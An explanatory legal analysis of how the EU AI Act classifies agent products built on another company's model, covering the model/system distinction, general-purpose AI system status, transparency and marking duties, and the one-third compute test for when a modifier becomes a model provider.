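# Are agent frameworks built on third-party models "general-purpose AI systems" under the EU AI Act?

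## Models, systems and providers in the AI Act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, taking actions such as searching the web or sending an email. Many firms that sell agents rent the model from another company and write the software around it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them, so these firms need to know which of the two they supply.

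A finished agent is normally an AI system under the Act, and often a "general-purpose AI system" (GPAI system). The firm that builds and sells the agent is normally the provider of that system, but adding tools to another company's model does not by itself make the firm the provider of the model.

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission takes the view in its FAQ that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions are enough to cover them. It expects an agent typically to contain a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) and to count as an AI system, because an agent usually has some kind of interface. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The words "Agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They appear as one type of AI system in a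 list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. This is consistent with the Commission's view, but a code in such a list is weak evidence of what the legislature thinks an agent is.

### The parts of an agent and the things firms sell

An agent has five parts. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text based on numerical parameters that its developer set during training. The instructions are text, written by the builder, that the software puts at the start of every input to the model. The tools are functions such as a browser or a mail client. Because the model cannot operate them directly, it writes a structured request, which the software carries out before adding the result to the model's next input. Memory is a store of notes and past exchanges from which the software copies items that seem relevant into that input. The planning loop is the program that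 calls the model again after each action until the task ends or the loop reaches a limit.

Everything on that list except the model is ordinary software or plain text, and a builder can rewrite all of it without changing the model's parameters.

An "agent framework" is software that connects a model to tools, memory and a planning loop. Firms use the term for products with quite different legal positions.

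A code library is a package that developers download and connect to a model of their own choosing. Because it contains no model, it is certainly not a GPAI model. It is probably not an AI system either, since it usually can't infer or generate anything without a model. However, the Commission also counts logic- and knowledge-based software as AI, so a library that shipped with its own symbolic planner might qualify as an AI system even without a trained model. Ordinarily, the developer who connects a model and sells the result creates the system.

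A hosted platform already has models connected. Customers log in, write instructions, choose tools and let the platform run the agent. Since the platform has both a model and an interface, it looks like an AI system even before a customer builds anything. A customer who then offers an agent to the public under its own brand may be the provider of another system, so one agent can have two system providers.

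The simplest case is a finished agent product, which comes with a model connected and a firm's name on it. In the running example, a firm (the builder) sells an office agent under its own brand to companies in the EU. The agent runs on another company's model through an API (application programming interface), which means the builder's software sends text to the model company's servers and gets text back. The agent can read email, browse the web and run code. The builder wrote the instructions, the tools, the memory and the loop. It has no copy of the model's parameters and has not changed them.

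### Seven definitions

The classification of the office agent turns on seven definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out in full.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to work with some degree of autonomy. It infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may or may not adapt after deployment. The office agent clearly meets this definition. It reads emails and web pages, works out what to write or do next to fulfil the user's request, and changes files and mailboxes as a result. The European Commission interprets the definition broadly in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), where even quantum computers and biological systems count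 as machine-based if they provide computing capacity.

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their market launch. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text, though it allows exceptions in both directions. The large language models behind commercial agents typically qualify.

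Article 3(66) defines a GPAI system as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, both for direct use and for integration into other AI systems. An agent that can read email, browse the web and run code is an obvious candidate, but one that can only rebook train tickets is harder to classify.

Article 3(3) sets two conditions for being a provider. The firm must develop an AI system or a GPAI model, or have someone develop it. It must also place the result on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark. Whether it charges money is irrelevant. The builder meets both conditions for the office agent. For the model it seems to meet neither. It did not develop the model or commission it, and "placing on the market" means the *first* supply on the EU market, under Article 3(9), which the model company has already made. (If the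 model company does not offer the model in the EU at all, this second argument gets weaker.)

The European Commission relies on the same point about first supply in its example of an employer that gives its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. It says the employer is not the model's provider and has no duty to check the model's compliance. But a firm that builds such a model into its own AI system may face the Act's rules on AI systems.

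The builder is a downstream provider, which Article 3(68) defines as the provider of an AI system, including a GPAI system, that integrates an AI model, whether the provider supplies the model itself or gets it from another company under a contract. The builder can therefore sell a GPAI system built on another company's GPAI model without becoming the provider of that model.

Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The companies that buy the office agent are deployers. A company that builds an agent for its own staff and never sells it can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes first supply for a firm's own use.

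The last of the seven is the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, sales and promotional materials and statements, and technical documentation. The builder's website is therefore part of the legal analysis. A sentence there about screening job applicants could matter more than anything in the agent's code, since classification as high-risk often depends on the intended purpose.

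### How a model becomes a system

Article 3 doesn't define "AI model" or set out where a model stops and a system begins. The nearest guidance is in Recital 97 of the preamble, under which models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, and the recital's only example is a user interface. The recital also lists API access among the ways to place a model on the market. So a company that sells API access to its model is supplying a model, and the builder turns it into a system by adding an interface, tools and other components.

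Under the recital, the model rules continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. A model company that puts its own model into its own agent therefore has duties for both the model and the system. In the office-agent example, these two sets of duties fall on different firms.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal information page, a recital isn't binding by itself, but regulators and judges use it to interpret the articles. Recital 97 mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models" but doesn't specify how much modification that takes. The Commission has since proposed a test that compares the computing power used for the modification with that used for the original training.

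Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found the boundary between models and systems ambiguous nearly everywhere. They attribute much of this ambiguity to the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. Between 2019 and 2024 the OECD broadened the meaning of "model" from a representation of the world to something close to the logic of the whole system. For present-day neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them with any other components.

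Under that division, the office agent's instructions, tools, memory and loop all belong to the system. The proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with recital 97 and an engineer could apply it. Sun and colleagues also describe the Chinese AlienChat dispute, in which a court drew a similar line. The court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because the components they had added elicited the behaviour.

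### Which rules apply to what, and from when

| Object | Rules | Start date | Who is responsible in the office-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | Chapter V | 2 August 2025 | The model company |
| All AI systems | Article 5 (prohibited practices) | 2 February 2025; two additions on 2 December 2026 | The builder and its customers |
| Systems that interact with people or generate content | Article 50 (transparency) | 2 August 2026 | Mainly the builder |
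| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | Chapter III | 2 December 2027 | The builder and its customers, if the agent qualifies |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | Chapter III | 2 August 2028 | Nobody, unless the agent is part of such a product |

Chapter V binds only the providers of GPAI models. Under Article 53 they must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own obligations, so the chapter benefits the builder. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The law presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class.

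Chapter III requires providers of high-risk systems to have risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment before launch. Article 50 imposes much lighter obligations and can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission, it covers agents that interact with people or generate content. An office agent that drafts emails does both, so its builder must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system and that others can detect that the content is AI-generated.

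Systems outside these groups are still subject to a few rules, although the Commission describes them as having no requirements. The prohibitions apply to every system, and Article 4 still requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, though the Omnibus softened this duty.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk rules, which was originally 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines. Recital 40 attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of standards, with a delay of at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I. The legislature dropped the link and set the delays at those maximums. Guidance from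 before July 2026 often still shows the original dates.

Several transitional rules soften the timetable:

- Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a release that looks new can still benefit. A builder may find that its supplier's documentation duties have not yet begun.
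- Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in the way Article 50(2) requires.
- High-risk systems that reach the market before the new start dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agent builders revise their products constantly, so this exemption may not last them long.

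### Who enforces the Act, and who interprets it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to GPAI model providers on 24 August. Providers whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reads the requests as the end of a cooperative grace period. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which a builder can use if its model supplier withholds documentation.

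The builder of the office agent will normally answer to national market surveillance authorities rather than the AI Office. Article 75(1), as amended by the Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a GPAI model when the same provider or corporate group developed both. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. An independent builder using a third-party model normally falls outside both groups. Two near-identical office agents can therefore have different supervisors, depending on who developed the underlying model.

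Those authorities will rely on the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says this explicitly about the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, and the same is true of the guidelines on GPAI models and on high-risk systems. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice because Article 99(1) requires member states to take them into account when implementing penalties. A builder that follows them has a respectable argument before a regulator but could still lose in a court that interprets Article 3 differently.

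## Deciding whether an agent product is a general-purpose AI system

Most agent products clearly meet two of the three elements in Article 3(66), because they are AI systems and run on GPAI models. The difficult cases usually concern the third element, the capability to serve a variety of purposes.

### The elements of Article 3(66)

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that the law should treat agents as AI systems, not as models. They say agents fit the definition in Article 3(1), although it does not mention actions. In their view, its list of outputs (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) only gives examples, and an agent's actions depend on text or numbers that the model has already produced. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that agents meet every part of the definition. An agent with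 memory meets even the optional part about adapting after deployment, because its behaviour changes as its notes accumulate.

An agent is based on a GPAI model if the model that drives it is one. Some agents use several models, with a large one planning the work and small specialised ones doing most of it. These agents probably qualify, because Article 3(66) doesn't require every model in a system to be general-purpose. An agent that runs entirely on small models, each trained with less than the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23 FLOP, probably does not qualify, however versatile it is. Hacker and Holweg expect this gap in coverage to widen as small models improve.

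The Act does not say how many purposes make a "variety", but its wording suggests that purposes differ from tasks. Article 3(63) uses "tasks" for what a GPAI model can do, while Article 3(66) uses "purposes" for systems. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that extracts data from PDF invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. Those are four tasks but arguably one purpose, paying valid invoices. The office agent can answer a customer, research a competitor and repair a spreadsheet script, which have little to do with each other.

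### Direct use "as well as" integration

The definition ends with the words "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". Read literally, it covers only products that allow both. An agent that people use in an app but that no other AI system can call would fall outside it, so a builder could avoid the label by not offering an API.

This reading is probably wrong. Recital 100 of the Act has "or" where the article has "as well as", so people can use a GPAI system directly or integrate it into other AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include a chatbot that interacts directly with people as an example of a GPAI system, and the example doesn't depend on integration. The article's phrase makes more sense as a description of how such products reach users than as two conditions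 that must both be met.

A builder who still wants to apply the literal reading should not count every connection to other software as integration. The European Commission treats a customer that connects an agent to its existing processes, without modifying the agent, as a direct user. Linking the agent to the customer's accounting software is therefore not integration into another AI system.

### Capability or the seller's stated limits

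Suppose the builder also sells an agent solely for processing invoices. Hacker and Holweg say that capability decides whether it is a GPAI system, so an agent that a deployer confines to a few tasks remains one as long as it can still serve other purposes. Article 3(66) supports them because it uses the word "capability" and not the defined term "intended purpose", which depends on the seller's own statements.

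Recital 100 refers to the capability that the *system* has as a result of the integration, so the sensible test is what a user can get the finished product to do without rebuilding it. The model behind the invoice agent could write poetry or plan a holiday, but if that were enough, every system built on a GPAI model would be a GPAI system, and the last element of the definition would be redundant.

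If the builder makes the invoice agent by taking the office agent, leaving the chat box and all the tools in place, and writing in the terms of service that customers may only process invoices, the product is still a GPAI system. The builder could instead write software that passes only invoices to the model, accepts only a fixed set of fields in return, and has no tools except a connection to the accounting system. Although this version could be marketed the same way, it probably isn't a GPAI system.

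An instruction telling the model to refuse other work is an intermediate case. Users can often get around such instructions, so a regulator would have to test whether this one holds. If users can get the invoice agent to plan a holiday by phrasing the request cleverly, the agent still has the capability.

| Product | AI system? | Based on a GPAI model? | Variety of purposes? | GPAI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
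| Bare code library | Probably not | No | Not without a model | No |
| Hosted platform | Yes | Yes, if it offers one | Yes | Yes |
| Office agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice agent limited only by its terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice agent limited by its design | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The European Commission lends some support to the answer for the library. It says that free and open-source software and tools for integration into an AI system are not subject to Article 50 if they do not "in part or in whole" constitute an AI system themselves. The words "in part" are unhelpful, since a library becomes part of an AI system when it is integrated. The hosted platform is the clearest case of a GPAI system, because customers can use it directly and also build other systems on it. Those other systems need their own assessment, because a customer could use a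 general-purpose platform to build an agent that only sorts invoices.

### What officials have said

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the existing definitions cover agents. The answer relies on the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model, and doesn't mention GPAI systems. The Commission says it can only describe what is "typically" true of agents, because people use the word for different kinds of things.

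In April 2026, however, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of GPAI systems and that the transparency requirements for generative AI also apply to them, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

These statements are compatible, since every GPAI system is an AI system, but a builder could misread both. The Service Desk says that the rules for GPAI models "also apply to AI agents" but not which firm has to follow them, and Virkkunen's remark might wrongly suggest that the Act has a body of rules for GPAI systems. Her "mainly" also allows for agents that are not GPAI systems. In the July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission mentions "agentic AI systems" alongside GPAI systems, which suggests that it does not regard every agent as a GPAI system.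 A spoken remark and a preliminary answer are weak authority, and the wording of Article 3(66) should count for more.

### Where the scholars part

Scholars mostly agree about the classification. Nannini and colleagues find "two distinct regulatory objects" in an agent built on another company's model. This resolves the ambiguity in the Service Desk answer. The model rules apply to the model inside the office agent, but the agent's builder does not have to comply with them.

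*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the non-profit The Future Society, was an early analysis of the question. Hacker and Holweg cite it for the view that an agent can be a GPAI system if its model enables it to handle a sufficiently broad range of tasks. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) extend the report's analysis and examine how duties are divided among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer.

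The division follows from what each firm knows and controls. The model company can reduce the chance that its model reproduces private training data, and can do so once for all the agents built on it. But it can't foresee every risk that arises from a particular set of tools. In the office-agent example, only the builder knows that the agent can both read a mailbox and write to strangers, and only the customer knows what is in the mailbox. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the firms can't complete risk management upstream and have to keep revising it in deployment. Under the voluntary code of practice for GPAI models, companies whose models carry systemic risk should also test them with tools and agent software attached, but these tests can't cover every product later built on them.

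Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement works. Gardhouse and colleagues think that rules organised around separate models and systems will likely fail to address risks that emerge when agents operate in real settings, and that legislators need to change their approach soon. According to Nannini and colleagues, *Ahead of the Curve* was similarly pessimistic about the technical standards then in preparation. Nannini and colleagues are more interested in how to comply with the existing rules. They think a builder's basic task is to list everything the agent does, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than to classify its architecture. That seems right as practical advice, because little depends on the GPAI-system label.

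Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that divides a job among several agents and coordinates their work. They discuss a new legal category of "GPAI agents" for very general agents that other firms build on, with duties like those of model companies. Their best example is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. Such an agent could do enormous damage, yet it fits none of the Act's high-risk categories, and any duties to assess systemic risk fall on the model company.

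The argument for the new category is that dealing with a shared risk once, at its source, is more efficient, and that the software around a model can create risks that the rules for the model don't cover. Hacker and Holweg counter that most of the risk originates in the model, that another layer of duties would burden small firms, and that other EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability already cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, although their paper calls for a fundamental shift in oversight. The case for the category depends mainly on how much risk the surrounding software adds, which could well be a lot for an agent with permission to install code on millions of machines.

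### What the label changes

The label changes very little. Hacker and Holweg call the distinction between GPAI systems and other AI systems "largely a theoretical one", because Chapter V applies to models and no chapter contains duties for GPAI systems as such. The term does appear in several articles:

- Article 25(1)(c) mentions GPAI systems among the systems that a firm can turn into high-risk ones by changing their purpose, but it applies to other AI systems too.
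- Article 50(2) mentions them among the systems whose output needs marking, but again covers any AI system that generates content.
- Article 75(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged, concerns GPAI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it.

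Article 75(2) is therefore where the label could affect an independent builder in practice. A national authority supervises the office agent, but the AI Office may join an investigation because the agent is a GPAI system.

Article 75(1) as amended, the main rule on supervision, doesn't use the term "general-purpose AI system". Which authority supervises an agent depends on who developed the model and the system, not on how many purposes the agent serves. The AI Office supervises a narrow invoice agent if a model company develops it on its own model, while a national authority supervises a far more general office agent if its model comes from a different firm.

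Even when one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise AI systems related to products covered by Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group. A customer that misuses a model company's agent would therefore answer to a national authority, although the agent's provider answers to the AI Office.

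### Prohibited practices

Some duties apply to an agent builder whether or not its product is a general-purpose AI system, and whatever the product's risk class. The European Commission singles out the Article 5 bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It says compliance may require design safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

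Hacker and Holweg read these bans more strictly. For predictive policing or emotion recognition at work, they think a provider breaks the law only if it designed the system for that purpose. For manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring, they think it is enough that the system can generally behave in the prohibited way, even if nobody intended it. Taken literally, this would outlaw almost any agent with a capable language model, since almost all such agents can write manipulative text. The Commission's focus on likely harm is more workable. Still, Hacker and Holweg are right that a builder can't defend a manipulative agent by saying it was only meant to be general-purpose.

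Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12 of the Omnibus, a provider breaks this ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A builder that adds an image generator to its office agent therefore needs to consider filters and abuse detection. If it relies on its supplier's safeguards, it should check that they still work inside the agent.

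### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50(1) requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission applies this duty to agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with others while making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. The July guidelines confirm that a company offering an agent under its own name is the provider responsible.

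It expects a good deal from them:

- An agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.
- If the builder can't tell in advance whether the agent will meet people, it should design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.
- The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

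The Commission added the requirement that an agent disclose the person behind it. Article 50(1) doesn't include this requirement, and a court might not enforce it.

The European Commission counts the ability to write and send messages to people as a form of direct interaction, so the notice duty in Article 50(1) can apply to an agent's emails. It makes an exception when a human properly reviews the output and sends it as the main correspondent. If an employee checks and sends the office agent's draft, the recipient needs no notice. If the agent sends the email itself, the builder should make sure that it contains one. Exchanges between machines that are not meant to reach people fall outside the duty. Hacker and Holweg, writing before the guidelines came out, took a narrower view. They thought that an agent could email a restaurant without revealing itself, because the recipient does not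 interact directly with the system, and that only something like a live chat triggers the duty.

The European Commission has probably formally adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them with all language versions available. Translations have since appeared on the guidelines' page.

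### Marking what the agent produces

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make it detectable as artificial. For agents, the European Commission distinguishes between content that people perceive and the steps that lead to it. The office agent's reports and emails therefore need marking, but its intermediate reasoning and web requests do not. The source code it writes does not need marking either, including comments that are an integral part of the code. The requirement does not apply to assistance with standard editing or to changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, so correcting the spelling in someone's letter is exempt.

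The marking duty may not apply to most of the invoice agent's work, because the Commission excludes systems used in internal analytical processes to extract and structure data without summarising it. If the agent starts writing to suppliers about missing invoices, the duty applies to those letters because they are generated text.

A builder may rely on marks that the model company or another supplier adds, but it remains responsible for showing that they meet the requirements. It can't assume that the marks exist, because Article 50 does not explicitly apply to GPAI models and the Commission only encourages model companies to add marks at the model level. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing how the model chooses its words, and a builder that rents its model through an API normally can't control that process. If its supplier provides no watermark, the builder may have to use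 other techniques that the Commission mentions, such as metadata, logging or fingerprinting.

People who come across marked content must also have a means of detecting the marks. The requirement that watermark detection be interoperable starts later, on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' law firm briefing *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

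## Deciding whether the builder has become a provider of the model

The GPAI-system label changes little for an agent builder, but becoming the provider of a GPAI model would make the builder subject to the duties in Chapter V. A builder can become a provider by retraining another company's model heavily enough, or by bringing a model into the EU that its developer has kept out, but most agent builders do neither.

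The Act doesn't specify how much a firm must change a model to become the provider of the modified model. The main source on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July 2025. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these are probably errors rather than signs of a revision. Mayer Brown describes the content of the 2025 text, and on 1 May 2026 the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gave the 2025 date and listed no later version.

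### The one-third test

The Chapter V duties arise only if the model is a GPAI model. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language (including code and speech), images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't a GPAI model, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its set of tasks is too narrow.

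A downstream modifier is a firm that changes another company's GPAI model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on additional data). The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the resulting model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

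The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. The Commission approximates training compute for standard dense large language models as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). If a builder retrains the whole of such a model, P is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out. Under this approximation, the builder exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as many training tokens as the original developer.

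### Why prompts, tools and planning loops don't count

The European Commission counts the cumulative compute used to train a model if the model has systemic risk, and otherwise counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

Nothing the builder of the office agent wrote falls under either heading. The instructions, tools and planning loop don't change the model's parameters. Neither does retrieval, in which the software searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input. An agent in heavy use can use a lot of computing power, but only to run the model, so the builder's training compute is zero.

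A builder might worry that a planning loop adds to a model's cumulative compute, because providers should as a general rule count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and a planning loop arguably makes a model more capable. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) excluded activities that improve capabilities when the model is running, and gave scaffolding (the software around a model) as its example. The final guidelines don't mention scaffolding, but this probably changes nothing, because the estimate still covers only compute used for training. The European Commission also writes that firms may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", so integration alone is evidently not a modification.

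Giving the office agent a memory doesn't change the model if the agent only stores notes and reads them back later. But if the builder periodically retrains the model on its users' corrections, it is modifying the model and should count the compute used. The Commission doesn't explain whether a series of small retraining runs adds up to one modification, so a cautious builder would keep a running total of that compute.

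Builders that train a model on practice runs of their own agent may also need to count the compute used for those runs. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the firm later discards. If a builder generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. An agent that learns by trial and error can produce many discarded attempts, so the formula above could give a total that is much too low.

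Some model companies offer fine-tuning through an API. The builder uploads examples, and the model company trains a custom version on its own servers and keeps the parameters. The European Commission says that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. The model company could therefore count as the modifier, and the custom version would then be part of its existing model. This has to be assessed case by case, and the builder could instead count as the modifier.

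### Working the numbers

Suppose the builder of the office agent obtains a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of office correspondence. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the original training run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 33,000 times what the builder used. The builder would have to train on about 33 trillion tokens to reach it.

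A builder that knows its hardware better than its token count can use the European Commission's other formula, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually achieved. For 64 chips running for a week at half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the result is about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 30 times the compute of the first example but only a thousandth of the threshold. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, but an error of that size would not bring this result close to the threshold.

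Builders often don't know how much compute went into the original model. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, complained that many model providers don't disclose the figure. If a builder can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for one without. The builder's threshold is a third of the substituted figure.

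| What the builder knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification | Tokens needed to reach it with 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Its training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 33 trillion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5.6 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 56 billion |

A builder that doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train normally faces a stricter test, because most models in either class took more than the figure used in its place. The difference is largest in the last row. A model without systemic risk may have taken almost 10^25 FLOP to train, so a builder that doesn't know this could face a threshold a hundred times lower than one that does. Training on 56 billion tokens is a large project, but a well-funded agent company could do it.

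Overestimating a model's training compute makes the threshold look higher than it is. If a builder believes that a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train when it really took 2 × 10^25, the builder will think it can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on modifications, although the true limit is about 6.7 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of times less compute than either limit, so this error would not affect the result.

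### What a modifier has to do if it crosses the line

When a modifier becomes a provider, the European Commission requires its technical documentation to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content to cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. In *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the view that these duties apply immediately, even if the original model is old enough to have until August 2027 to comply.

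The modifier's obligations are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model then counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the additional duties in Article 55. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification.

A modifier could also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24. The modifier becomes a provider because the added compute is more than a third of the original. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This example isn't in the guidelines, but the result seems to follow from their method of calculating cumulative compute.

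### A builder that trains nothing

A builder can become a model provider without changing the model's parameters. This can happen if it gets a model outside the EU from a developer whose licence forbids any use in the EU, puts the model into its office agent and sells the agent to companies in Germany.

The model's developer is normally its provider, even if it never supplied the model in the EU itself. In the European Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market when the agent does, and the developer is responsible for it. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside AI systems meant for the EU, the firm that brings the model into the EU is the provider instead. Having no European customers probably does not shift the responsibility to that firm.

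Since the builder has not modified the model, its duties can't be limited to a modification, and it would presumably have to meet them for the whole model. It would need to document how another company trained the model and publish a summary of training content it has never seen. It probably couldn't comply, and it would also be breaking the licence. Builders should check their suppliers' terms for territorial restrictions before launching in the EU, particularly if they download a model instead of renting it.

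The legal basis for this rule is weaker than the Commission's wording suggests. Under Article 3(3), a provider must both develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market. The builder in this example has only placed it on the market. The Commission reasonably wants every GPAI model used in the EU to comply with the Act, but a court might find that the definition doesn't cover this builder. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a second builder who imports the same model, because "placing on the market" means the first supply.

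### What changed in the 2025 consultation

The Commission consulted on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The AI Office's working document proposed a much lower threshold for treating modifiers as providers than the Commission adopted.

| | Proposal of April 2025 | Guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model | More than 10^22 FLOP; generates text or images | More than 10^23 FLOP; generates language, or images or video from text |
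| Modifier gets the ordinary provider duties | Modification takes more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Modification takes more than a third of the original model's compute |
| Modifier gets the systemic-risk duties | Modification of a systemic-risk model takes more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or original training and modification together exceed 10^25 | Modification of a systemic-risk model takes more than a third of the original model's compute |
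| Developer changes its own model | Can create a new model | Remains the same model |
| Developer has excluded the EU | Developer is still the provider | Firm that brings the model in is the provider |

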